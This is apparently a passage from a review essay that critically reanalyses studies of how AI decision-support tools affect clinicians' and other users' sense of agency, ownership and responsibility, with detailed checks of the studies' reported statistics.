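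According to Fregosi, who worked on the study, overall accuracy passed a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Among experienced clinicians, accuracy rose by about one standard deviation (0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.47, *p* = 0.045). Confidence was also maintained overall, and the gains were larger for complex cases (*p* = 0.034). Less experienced clinicians became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate, perhaps because two rival explanations gave them a lot to process.

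The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. A confidence interval with a lower bound as high as 0.50 would normally come with a *p*-value far below 0.001, so the two were probably calculated in different ways. The abstract also limits the gain among experienced clinicians to complex cases, but gives "an overall accuracy increase of 0.24". If this meant 24 percentage points across all readings, the improvement would have been obvious, yet Fregosi reports only that overall accuracy was no worse. The safest conclusion is that the format did no clear harm and may have helped experienced readers with hard images. Even that gain could come partly from looking at each image twice, because no group took a second look without the maps.

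Fregosi also reports that 57% of participants rated the format as useful, significantly more than half (*p* = 0.015). Both figures fit 165 of 288 ratings, with each of 16 clinicians rating each of 18 images. They cannot come from a count of clinicians, because nine of 16 is 56%, ten of 16 is 62.5%, and a nine-to-seven split would give a *p*-value of 0.80.

The 57% is therefore almost certainly a percentage of ratings pooled across clinicians, and the test assumes that each of the 288 ratings came from a different clinician. If ratings from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.3, the 288 ratings carry about as much information as 47 independent ones. A 57% majority among 47 ratings could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.3), so the study doesn't establish whether most clinicians found the format useful.

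Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the judicial format may be effective at "preserving a sense of agency". They report no measure of agency and infer this from the design, which requires the clinician to choose. The rise in confidence is not evidence of preserved agency either, since a good argument from the tool can make a clinician surer of an answer.

The experiment can't show that the format preserves agency better than an ordinary tool. The researchers didn't ask about agency, and even if they had, no participant used a tool that gives a single recommendation, so there was nothing to compare. The missing comparison also weakens their claim that the format reduces automation bias. Clinicians can't follow a wrong recommendation if the tool never makes one, but they can still be persuaded by the wrong map, and testing the claim would require comparing how often each happens. The results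 may also not apply to diagnoses that clinicians have to come up with themselves, since a spine surgeon has both "fracture" and "no fracture" in mind before she looks.

### The forerunner with similar cases

A year earlier, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, tried a related idea with 16 orthopaedists, ten specialists and six residents (doctors still training in the specialty). Each doctor diagnosed 18 spine X-rays alone. For each image, a tool then showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's diagnosis, and one had the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer.

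The researchers wanted to avoid the loss of skill that ready answers might cause, though they acknowledge that this effect still needs strong evidence. They also worry that doctors may defer to a machine to protect themselves against accusations of negligence, and that they will do so more readily the more accurate the machine is.

Doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, or about 6%. Eleven changes corrected an error and five introduced one, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. That gain could easily be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur randomly about one time in five. Readers can use the published rates to work out who made the changes.

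| | Readings | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 180 | 10 | 2 | 76% | 81% |
| 6 residents | 108 | 1 | 3 | 83% | 81% |

Nearly all the benefit went to the specialists, as in the 2025 study. But the specialists had more errors to correct, because the residents did better without help. Cabitza and colleagues suggest the residents may have tried harder, since they spent about 15% longer on the task and competed informally with one another.

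Although the residents' accuracy did not improve, they rated the similar cases as significantly more useful than the specialists did, which is a good reason not to treat usefulness ratings as a sign of anything else, including agency. Here the researchers state explicitly that doctors rated usefulness after every decision, on a four-point scale. The average was 2.7, and 62% of the 288 ratings were in the upper half. The researchers describe this as a large majority "of respondents", but it is a majority of ratings. The 57% in the 2025 study is probably also a share of ratings. Assuming the same correlation of 0.3 between one doctor's ratings, even 62% would not be significantly more than half (*p* ≈ 0.1).

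When doctors' confidence changed, it went up about twice as often as it went down. This may be because two of the three example X-rays on the screen always had the same diagnosis the doctor had given, so she saw more evidence for her answer than against it, whether or not she was right. That arrangement might well strengthen her feeling that the diagnosis was her own, but it would do so by favouring her first judgement. It may also partly explain why so few diagnoses changed.

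A tool can influence a doctor's diagnosis without recommending one. Clinicians on the research team reviewed several of the X-rays and found some for which the similar cases retrieved by the tool were misleading. One image contained a fracture that is hard to see on a plain X-ray, but the closest matches had no fracture. Another image had no fracture, but its closest match did. A doctor who relied on these matches could have missed the first patient's fracture and ordered an unnecessary scan for the second. She would also have had no recommendation to blame, and might have taken the mistaken comparison for her own reasoning.

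The researchers did not measure agency. They argue that similar cases carry little risk of over-reliance or lost skill because doctors still have to interpret the image themselves. The experiment covered 18 images in one sitting, so the researchers could observe how often doctors changed their answers, but not whether their skills would last.

### A pop-up that asks for critical appraisal

Interrupting clinicians just before they read the advice is a much smaller change to a tool than replacing the recommendation with two arguments. It is a simple form of *friction*, a design feature that deliberately slows users or makes them think before they accept advice. In *Unseen but Influential*, Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues (2026) tested such an interruption with ten general practitioners (GPs) and a mock-up of a patient-record system.

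Each GP worked through two written cases, thinking aloud and typing the findings into the record. When the GP clicked a button, the system displayed a diagnosis and a short rationale. For one case, it first showed a pop-up reminding the GP of her responsibility, and asked whether she agreed with the diagnosis. For the other case, the diagnosis appeared immediately. GPs could edit the diagnosis in both versions, and the researchers randomised the order of the versions and which case was used with each. The researchers had prepared the diagnoses beforehand with GPT-4, but the GPs believed the system was responding to what they typed.

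Seven GPs modified the diagnosis when they saw the pop-up, and only three did so without it. Those three were among the seven, so the difference comes from four people.

| | Modified without the pop-up | Did not modify without the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Modified with the pop-up** | 3 | 4 |
| **Did not modify with the pop-up** | 0 | 3 |

Hallaert and colleagues report this as a slight but significant effect (*p* = 0.0455). McNemar's test compares how many people changed in each direction, and they used an approximate version that is unreliable for so few people. If the pop-up had no effect, each of the four people who changed would have been equally likely to change in either direction. All four would change in the same direction one time in eight, so the exact *p*-value is 0.125. The two cases also differed, and four GPs thought the diagnoses were too focused on hospital medicine. With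 ten participants, the less convincing diagnosis could easily have appeared more often with the pop-up.

Afterwards, no GP reported noticing a difference between the two versions. Hallaert and colleagues take this as a sign that friction can influence decisions without people recognising it. That would matter for measuring agency by questionnaire, because clinicians can't report an influence they haven't noticed. But this interpretation requires that the pop-up had an effect and that GPs missed it, and the evidence for an effect is weak. If the pop-up had no effect, there was no influence for GPs to notice. They may also have forgotten the pop-up by the time of the interview, or not thought it worth mentioning because clinicians dismiss on-screen warnings all day.

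An eye tracker provided a second measure, pupil width, which increases with mental effort. Among the eight GPs with usable recordings, pupils widened by an average of 1.78 mm with the pop-up and 0.48 mm without it, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11). The 1.78 mm average is also suspiciously large, since mental effort usually widens the pupil by no more than about 0.5 mm.

GPs rated how far the language model had influenced their reasoning. The average was 2.64 (SD 1.46), which the researchers interpret as low to moderate. Trust in its diagnoses averaged 3.11. The spread on influence is wide for a short rating scale, so some GPs must have felt a good deal of influence and others almost none. Ten whole-number answers to a single question can't average 2.64, so the researchers may have combined several questions or counted a different number of answers. They report one influence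 figure for the whole session, which can't show whether the pop-up changed how influenced GPs felt. They asked no questions about agency or ownership.

Hallaert and colleagues gave a standard user experience questionnaire only for the version without the pop-up. Respondents rated the system as fairly clear and efficient but dull. The researchers say that user experience stayed the same in both versions, but a questionnaire about only one version can't show that.

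The interviews and observations are more informative about agency than the numbers. Some GPs accepted a diagnosis they disagreed with. Two of them found ways to reconcile the tool's diagnosis with their own after seeing it. A GP who does this may come to feel that the diagnosis is hers because she has supplied reasons for it, even though the reasons came afterwards. Two GPs complained that the diagnosis depended too much on the information entered and too little on what a physician learns in other ways, but nothing they typed could affect it. They seem to have believed that their actions influenced the result, as people do when they press dummy buttons at pedestrian crossings.

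### Telling physicians who is responsible

The pop-up mentioned the GP's responsibility, but the researchers did not test that message separately. Liu and Wu (2026) studied responsibility in a randomised trial, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians in China through an online research platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96 for analysis. Most were under 40 and already used AI.

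Each physician diagnosed ten short cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. She entered a diagnosis and rated her confidence, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from ChatGPT. If the two diagnoses matched, she moved on. If they differed, she could revise hers and rate her confidence again. The four groups received different information about responsibility, as ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's entry in a public register, explains:

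- *full responsibility*: the physician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences;
- *equal responsibility*: the physician and the AI system share responsibility equally;
- *dynamic responsibility*: reminders of responsibility appear when the physician and the AI disagree, and prompt her to check before she decides;
- *control*: no information about responsibility.

| Group (24 physicians each) | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
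|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference to either outcome, perhaps because they already assumed it. Physicians with dynamic responsibility were right 12.5 percentage points more often than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), and their confidence was much closer to their accuracy. Physicians with equal responsibility were much worse than the control group at judging their own accuracy. They were also right less often, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

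The second column shows *calibration*, how well confidence matches accuracy. Liu and Wu define it as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence in a final diagnosis, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its correctness, which is 1 or 0. But the figures make more sense as the difference between each physician's average confidence and share of correct answers. The dynamic group was wrong in 28% of cases, so case-by-case differences could average 0.040 only if its members had almost no confidence in nearly every wrong answer and almost complete confidence in nearly every right one. If the figures do compare averages, and the differences reflect overconfidence, average confidence was about 0.88 in the equal group and 0.76 in the dynamic group.

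The accuracy results are harder to explain. Before the advice, the four groups were about equally accurate. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups then agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, and the equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Yet the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than the equal group's. Revising more often should have helped both groups if the AI's advice was mostly right, and hurt both if it was mostly wrong. The gap is possible only if physicians in the dynamic group were far better at telling good advice from bad. A prompt to check might achieve that, but it would be a large effect in a session that lasted about ten minutes, or less than a minute per case excluding the questionnaires. Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right,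 which would help to explain the gap.

It is also unclear whether responsibility caused the improvement. The dynamic group received a reminder of responsibility together with a prompt to verify the diagnosis, just when a second look was most useful. A plain message such as "You and the AI disagree; please check the findings again" might have worked just as well. A fifth group with that message would have shown whether the reminder of responsibility added anything.

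There are smaller doubts about the conduct of the trial. Liu and Wu say that they used simple randomisation, in which a computer assigns each person independently. This would leave exactly 24 physicians in each of four groups only about once in 900 trials. The platform may have stopped recruiting for a group once it had 24 usable participants, which is common but is not simple randomisation. Liu and Wu filed an analysis plan on a preregistration site, before collecting data by their account, but they entered the trial in the clinical register, ISRCTN, only after it had ended. The journal published an editorial notice about the late registration and advised readers to be careful. ISRCTN dates the first enrolment to 1 December 2025, before the ethics approval on 27 December. One of the dates may be a clerical error, but the discrepancy makes it harder to confirm the order of events.

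For the sense of agency, the trial's main weakness is that it assigned responsibility but did not measure whether physicians felt it. A physician may read that responsibility is shared equally and still feel fully responsible, because she knows that only she can lose her licence. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, an effect psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, but they acknowledge that this is only a plausible explanation and that they did not measure it. A single question after the last case about how responsible physicians felt would have tested it directly.

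Physicians rated how much credit they gave themselves for the diagnoses, on a scale from 1 to 7. Self-credit is close to decision ownership, but a physician can take little credit for an idea and still regard the decision to accept it as her own. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups gave themselves less credit than the others did, and they reported less mental effort and better collaboration with the AI.

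Lower self-credit therefore went with both the best and the worst accuracy in the trial, so a hospital could not have used the credit ratings alone to tell the two groups apart. The ratings may also have been accurate, since these groups revised their diagnoses more often in response to the AI. As a measure of feeling, though, they have the same circularity problem as Liu and Li's legal scenarios, because a physician who has just read that she and the AI share responsibility equally has a strong hint about how to divide the credit. This explains the dynamic group's ratings less well, since its instructions did not mention an equal split. The credit ratings were not among the trial's main outcomes, and the register lists no secondary ones, so this finding is best treated as a lead for another study.

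### Letting the tool do more of the work

Researchers can also vary how much of the task the tool does. In the flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, people felt less that they had caused a manoeuvre as the computer took over more of it. If physicians respond the same way, a tool that acts more independently should weaken their sense of agency, even if it improves their work.

*The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Autonomy on Physicians Work Outcomes in Healthcare* (Grüning, Henkenjohann and colleagues, 2025) reports a *lab-in-the-field* experiment, which combines the control of a laboratory with participants who do the job in real life. Physicians made diagnoses and wrote reports with an AI system that explained its output, and the researchers examined the effects of giving the system more autonomy. Greater autonomy improved the physicians' objective performance and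 made them more willing to use the system, in both diagnosis and reporting. The researchers conclude that less autonomy for physicians could lead to better medical care.

This is a claim about autonomy, not about what physicians felt. The abstract reports no result on sense of agency, ownership or felt responsibility. Willingness to use the system is a poor substitute, because it could go with either a strong or a weak sense of agency. Two physicians might give the same answer about future use, one because an autonomous system frees her to concentrate on the decisions she cares about, the other because it spares her from deciding at all.

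An earlier plan from some of the same researchers came closer to measuring agency. In *Artificial Intelligence, Technostress and Work Outcomes in Healthcare*, Grüning, Henkenjohann and colleagues (2023) outlined a similar experiment on how power is divided between physicians and AI. They intended to measure *technostress*, or stress from working with technology, along with psychological and behavioural outcomes. Stress is still not a measure of agency, because a physician who has lost control of a decision may feel anxious or relieved, and having full control of a difficult decision may be the most stressful situation.

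This kind of experiment is especially interesting for research on ownership because it includes reporting. A physician who reaches a diagnosis herself and then edits an AI-drafted report may feel ownership of the diagnosis but not the wording. If she takes the diagnosis from the AI and explains it in her own words, she may feel the reverse. Researchers who repeat the experiment should therefore ask about the diagnosis and the report separately.

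Most of these experiments tested clinicians individually, each at a screen. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) studied how AI-based decision support affected decision-making and teamwork in a realistic simulation of anaesthesia, where clinicians often work in teams and under time pressure. Their methods included conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns in talk. They do not list sense of agency among the paper's topics.

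Conversation analysis of recordings can show what a rating can't, such as who first names a diagnosis, whether anyone questions it, and whether the team starts checking because of something a colleague noticed or something on the screen. Researchers could then compare these events with each person's later account of whose idea it was. The recording alone would not show what anyone felt. For example, an anaesthetist who reads the tool's suggestion aloud may be adopting it, testing it on her colleagues or just keeping them informed.

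Questionnaire answers are also harder to interpret when clinicians work in teams. An anaesthetist who disagrees that a decision was "entirely my own" may be thinking of the nurse who spotted the falling blood pressure rather than the tool. Low ownership scores could therefore be normal in teams with or without AI. Researchers would need to compare teams with and without the tool, and to ask on separate scales how much of the decision came from the clinician, her colleagues and the tool.

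### Which studies measured agency

None of the six studies is known to have found a higher, lower or unchanged sense of agency. Four did not measure it, and it does not appear in the abstract of the autonomy experiment or the topic list of the anaesthesia simulation. Two studies included a related rating. The GPs' influence rating can't be linked to the pop-up, so the self-credit ratings in the responsibility trial are the only result that compares clinicians' feelings about authorship between conditions.

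| Study | What differed | Participants | Nearest measure to agency | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues, 2025 | Before and after two opposed explanations | 16 surgeons and radiologists | Confidence, which rose most in complex cases | Not measured; inferred from the design |
| Cabitza and colleagues, 2024 | Before and after three similar cases | 16 orthopaedists | Confidence, with no significant overall change | Not measured |
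| Hallaert and colleagues | Pop-up or no pop-up | 10 GPs | Perceived influence, with one average for both versions | Not measured |
| Liu and Wu | Information about responsibility | 96 physicians | Self-credit, lower with equal and dynamic responsibility | Not measured; nor was felt responsibility |
| Grüning and colleagues, 2025 | Autonomy of the AI system | Physicians | Intention to use, higher with more autonomy | No result in the abstract |
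| Wolf and colleagues | Decision support in a simulated emergency | Anaesthesia staff | Talk within the team | Not a listed topic |

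## Direct comparisons from decisions outside medicine

Researchers outside medicine have more often asked people directly whether a result felt like their own. In four experiments, people prepared for a negotiation, answered email, invested money or judged moral dilemmas with help from AI. Two also collected agency ratings from people working without AI, a baseline that Fregosi's design lacks. But few participants were experts at their task and none made decisions that could harm a patient, so the results may not apply to diagnosis.

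### Keeping control but losing ownership

The largest of the four is *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, the source of the six short items on agency and ownership. In it, 800 members of the public prepared to negotiate food deliveries with a militia commander who controlled access to a refugee camp. They had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, about 7,000 words in all, and then answered questions about each side's aims and a possible deal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four interfaces:

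- *Reader*: the documents and a notepad, with no AI;
- *Chatbot*: the same, plus an assistant that could answer questions about the documents;
- *AI-Prefilled*: the assistant, plus a sheet of analysis that the AI had completed in advance;
- *Co-Evolving*: the assistant, plus the same sheet left empty, which the AI filled in as the person asked questions.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Reader (181 people) | Chatbot (260) | AI-Prefilled (206) | Co-Evolving (153) |
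|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision agency | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Ownership | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

Agency hardly differed. The published averages and spreads imply that people with AI rated it 0.07 points higher than people without (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to 0.29), so a large loss is unlikely. Ownership was 0.59 points lower with AI, and lower with the two analysis sheets than with the chatbot alone. Ownership ratings also varied more with AI. Their standard deviation was 1.10 in the Reader group and 1.60 in the Co-Evolving group, so some people may have lost a lot of ownership and others almost none. (Part of that difference could arise because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary.)

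People in the Co-Evolving group chose which questions to pursue and could reject later changes to the sheet. But they felt no more ownership than people who received a finished analysis, and the 0.13-point gap could easily be chance. Directing the AI apparently wasn't enough to make the result feel like their own when the AI did most of the writing.

The agency scores may have been similar across the four interfaces partly because of the questions. Two items covered control over how people prepared and what they used or ignored, and all four interfaces allowed both. All four also blocked copying and pasting, which could have affected answers to the item about feeling constrained. The share of assigned people who finished the study also differed between interfaces, ranging from 45% to 55% (*p* = 0.007). If people who felt that the AI was taking over were more likely to leave, the scores from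 those who finished are too high.

An experiment on email seems to contradict the agency result. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that turns the requests in an incoming email into multiple-choice questions and drafts a reply from the answers. Twelve Japanese adults replied to six formal emails in each of three ways: without AI, by writing their own prompt for an AI, and by answering the tool's questions. The researchers balanced the order. After each set, participants rated whether they felt they had written the replies, which the researchers called agency, and whether they felt they had controlled the content.

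Participants rated both agency and control lower with the question tool than without AI (*p* < 0.001 for each) or with ordinary prompting (*p* < 0.001 for agency and 0.006 for control). The sample was only twelve people, but they ranked the three methods very consistently. On a measure where 1 means that everyone ranked the methods in the same order, agency scored 0.95 and control 0.89. These scores don't measure how many points the ratings fell.

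The two experiments probably disagree because they measured different kinds of control. The negotiators rated control over how they worked, while the email writers rated control over what the reply contained. Someone using the question tool might accept a committee post by clicking "yes" and leave the AI to choose every word of the acceptance. She would have made the decision without writing the reply. On this reading, people in both experiments kept control of the process but felt less attached to the content. The email writers also tried all three methods, which may have made the differences in their ratings clearer, whereas each negotiator saw only one interface.

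A clinician could likewise control which findings she enters and whether she accepts the advice, but feel that the diagnosis and the reasoning came from the tool.

Producing text also differs from choosing a diagnosis, because a writer can point to the sentences she wrote. A diagnosis such as "pulmonary embolism" is worded the same whoever made it, and it does not show the examination and reasoning that make up most of a clinician's contribution. The email result applies most directly to referral letters and notes that an AI drafts and a clinician approves.

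Participants were more satisfied with the question tool than with either alternative, and they worked faster and with less effort, but their direct ratings of agency fell. A researcher who used satisfaction as a proxy for agency, as many do, would have wrongly concluded that the tool strengthened it.

In a follow-up, eight people used the tool for their own formal email over five days. Three reported less agency and control, and one described going from author to editor. The other five reported no change. They explained that the emails concerned them closely, that they checked the drafts carefully, or that they replaced words they would not normally use. Careful checking may protect the sense of agency in diagnosis too, but the interviews can't show that it does because there was no comparison group.

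### Making a plan before the AI responds

Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two ways for AI to advise investors. Their 21 participants, most of whom had experience with similar investments, built a portfolio from 31 funds for an imaginary, rather cautious investor. They first worked without AI, then revised the portfolio once with each of two assistants, in random order. *RecommendAI* named funds to buy or sell. *ExtendAI* asked the participant to write a plan with reasons, then inserted comments into it without recommending particular funds.

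After each round with an assistant, participants placed a slider between −50 ("decision was fully made by AI") and +50 ("decision was fully made by myself"). Reicherts and colleagues published no scores from this slider, so their paper doesn't show which assistant left people with a stronger sense of agency. They say they report only the perceptions of the assistants that differed meaningfully, so the slider scores may not have differed meaningfully. With 21 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small one. Participants did not use the slider in the round without AI, so it could not have shown whether either assistant lowered their sense of agency.

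The interviews give some support to ExtendAI. One participant said it gave "a bit more control and agency", and another admitted following RecommendAI without much thought. But a third participant reflected more with RecommendAI. Overall, 11 people preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

The behavioural figures for RecommendAI and ExtendAI measure different things. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades followed its suggestions, which is a rate of agreement. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades were not in the participant's written plan, which is a measure of changes of plan. The figures therefore do not show that RecommendAI had twice as much influence.

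Reicherts and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt less ownership with RecommendAI and blamed it for bad results. They base this on the gap between the 86% who were confident before the results and the 43% who were satisfied afterwards. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. The assistants differed by four people on confidence and five on satisfaction. Even if everyone who answered differently for the two assistants did so in the same direction, the exact *p*-values would be 0.125 and 0.06.

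If ExtendAI did strengthen agency, it may have done so because participants planned before they saw any advice, received no specific recommendation, or spent twice as long on the task (17.5 minutes, against 8.6 with RecommendAI). According to Reicherts and colleagues, participants also often failed to recognise what ExtendAI had contributed, so they may have felt more independent partly because they did not notice its influence.

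*Timing Matters* (2025) tested the effect of order more directly, in a study of people generating ideas with a language model. Those who first thought of ideas alone reported more autonomy and more ownership. In the researchers' statistical model, the increase in autonomy accounted for all of the increase in ownership. Like Liu and Li's model of responsibility, this model cannot prove which feeling came first, but the finding fits the view that people feel more like the source of a thought if they had it before the advice arrived.

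In research on writing, effort matters to ownership as well as order. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants most often defined ownership by how much of the work they had done themselves, and many liked being asked for their own position before the chatbot elaborated on it. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts. This suggests that giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may increase clinicians' sense of ownership more if they also have to write down their reasons. Writing reasons would take longer, so a fair test would need a comparison group that spends the same extra time on the case after seeing the advice.

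### Shifting towards the AI's view

The moral-decision experiment is closest to diagnosis in form, because people chose between two answers and wrote no text for the AI to improve. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered without advice. The others first heard answers from a group of actors posing as participants, from a supposed AI, or from a supposed AI that also gave a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The supposed AI was actually recordings in a synthetic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the advice went against the answer most people would consider right.

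The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from a set of reference answers, and interpreted a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 when the AI gave only answers, 1.23 when it also gave reasons, and 1.12 with the actors. The difference between the two AI groups was large (0.8 standard deviations) and statistically significant (*p* = 0.001).

This index is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues say that they derived the reference answers from the group without advice. If these were that group's typical answers, a small distance from them would indicate independence, not conformity. They presumably used the opposite answers, but do not say so. Averages above 1 are also impossible if the two choices score 0 and 1. Venerina and colleagues report no test comparing either AI group with the group without advice. If their reading of the index is right,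 the experiment shows that giving reasons made the AI more persuasive, but not how much an answer without reasons influenced participants.

The evidence on authorship comes from interviews, not measurements. Venerina and colleagues interviewed 20 people from each group that had received advice and asked whether disputed answers had felt entirely their own. One person who had heard the AI's reasoning acknowledged "something of a hint" but said "I felt that the authorship was mine". Another described the AI as confirming the right direction. The researchers present the interviews as illustrations and do not count how many people felt this way. They also do not link the quotations to the speakers' answers, so readers can't tell whether the answers of people who claimed authorship had shifted.

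Someone who had followed the actors also described the decision as their own, so the feeling of having made the decision oneself is not specific to AI. People who heard the AI's bare answers mostly dismissed it, and one called it "a soulless machine". If they kept their own view, they were right to say the decision was theirs.

Venerina and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Krügel and colleagues (2023), who found that people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence on them. But in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, donations did not change, even though chatbots shared more facts than human advisers and justified their recommendations more often. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that robots shifted people's moral choices as effectively as human advisers, but that people often moved back towards their first preference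 after hearing different advice.

### When the advice arrives and who does the work

| Experiment and type of help | When the AI contributed | What the person did | Agency | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, finished analysis | Before the person started | Read the analysis and wrote answers | Same as without AI | Lower than without AI |
| Negotiation, analysis built on request | As the person worked | Asked questions, reviewed changes and wrote answers | Same as without AI | Lower than without AI |
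| Email, AI's questions | Before the person wrote anything | Chose options and edited a draft | Lower than without AI | No separate rating |
| Investment, recommendations | Before the person formed a plan | Judged the suggestions and traded | No published scores | Not rated |
| Investment, comments on a plan | After the person wrote a plan | Planned, reconsidered and traded | No published scores | Not rated |
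| Moral dilemmas | Before the person answered | Chose one of two answers | Not rated | Interviews only |

Only the negotiation study measured agency and ownership separately, and the two did not change together. The email study's "agency" item was about who wrote the replies, which is closer to what the negotiation study measured as ownership. Despite their different labels, both studies found that people felt less like the author when an AI produced the content.

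The person's share of the work fits the ownership results better than the timing of the AI's input alone. In the negotiation study, whether the AI's analysis was ready at the start or built up during the task made no detectable difference to ownership, perhaps because the AI produced most of the analysis in both cases. However, neither group had to form a view before seeing the AI's analysis, so this comparison does not test the effect of having people form their own view first.

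### What to expect from clinicians

The best-supported prediction is that clinicians who can overrule a tool will still report being in control, but will feel less ownership of diagnoses whose reasoning the tool supplied. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's sense of having originated a decision. The negotiation results fit this prediction if the question is about authorship, but not if it is about freedom to choose.

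It is also reasonable to expect clinicians to feel more ownership when they record a diagnosis and their reasons before seeing the advice, though this is less certain. A third prediction is that a persuasive explanation can change a clinician's diagnosis while she still feels that it is hers. These experiments offer little support for this beyond a few quotations and the work of Krügel and colleagues.

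A single recommendation could have a stronger effect in medicine than in investing. Reicherts and colleagues point out that an investor can follow some suggestions and ignore others, while a clinician who receives one diagnosis often has to accept or reject all of it. If she accepts it, she has made no visible contribution to the answer.

**Expertise.** The negotiation study did not recruit professionals. Among people without AI, those with more negotiating experience prepared better, but this advantage disappeared with AI. If a diagnostic tool had the same effect, specialists might lose more ownership than novices, because their experience would matter less to the result. But specialists often have a diagnosis in mind before the tool offers one, which should protect their sense of authorship. Needing help may not reduce novices' sense of ownership. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*,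 42% of people were sure they could have done their high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for their low-ownership task.

**Liability.** Clinicians can lose a licence or face a lawsuit over their answers, unlike participants in the four experiments, and this may keep their felt responsibility high even when their ownership falls. The negotiation researchers included responsibility in their three-item ownership average, so that average might fall less among clinicians for that reason alone. Liability could also weaken the feeling of control, if clinicians follow the tool because they fear having to justify overruling it. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* notes that people who oversee automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little practical control over. A clinician in that position would report high responsibility and low control.

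The investors' money, the refugee camp and the people in the moral dilemmas were all imaginary. Real danger to a patient could make a clinician check the advice more carefully and so feel more ownership of the result. In the email study, some participants wanted the question tool mainly for unimportant messages or when time was short, which hints at this effect. Ownership might therefore fall most in routine cases and least when a patient is seriously ill. But seriously ill patients also leave less time for checking, which could reverse the pattern. Researchers could test this by varying case severity and the time allowed separately, and recording what clinicians check before accepting the advice.
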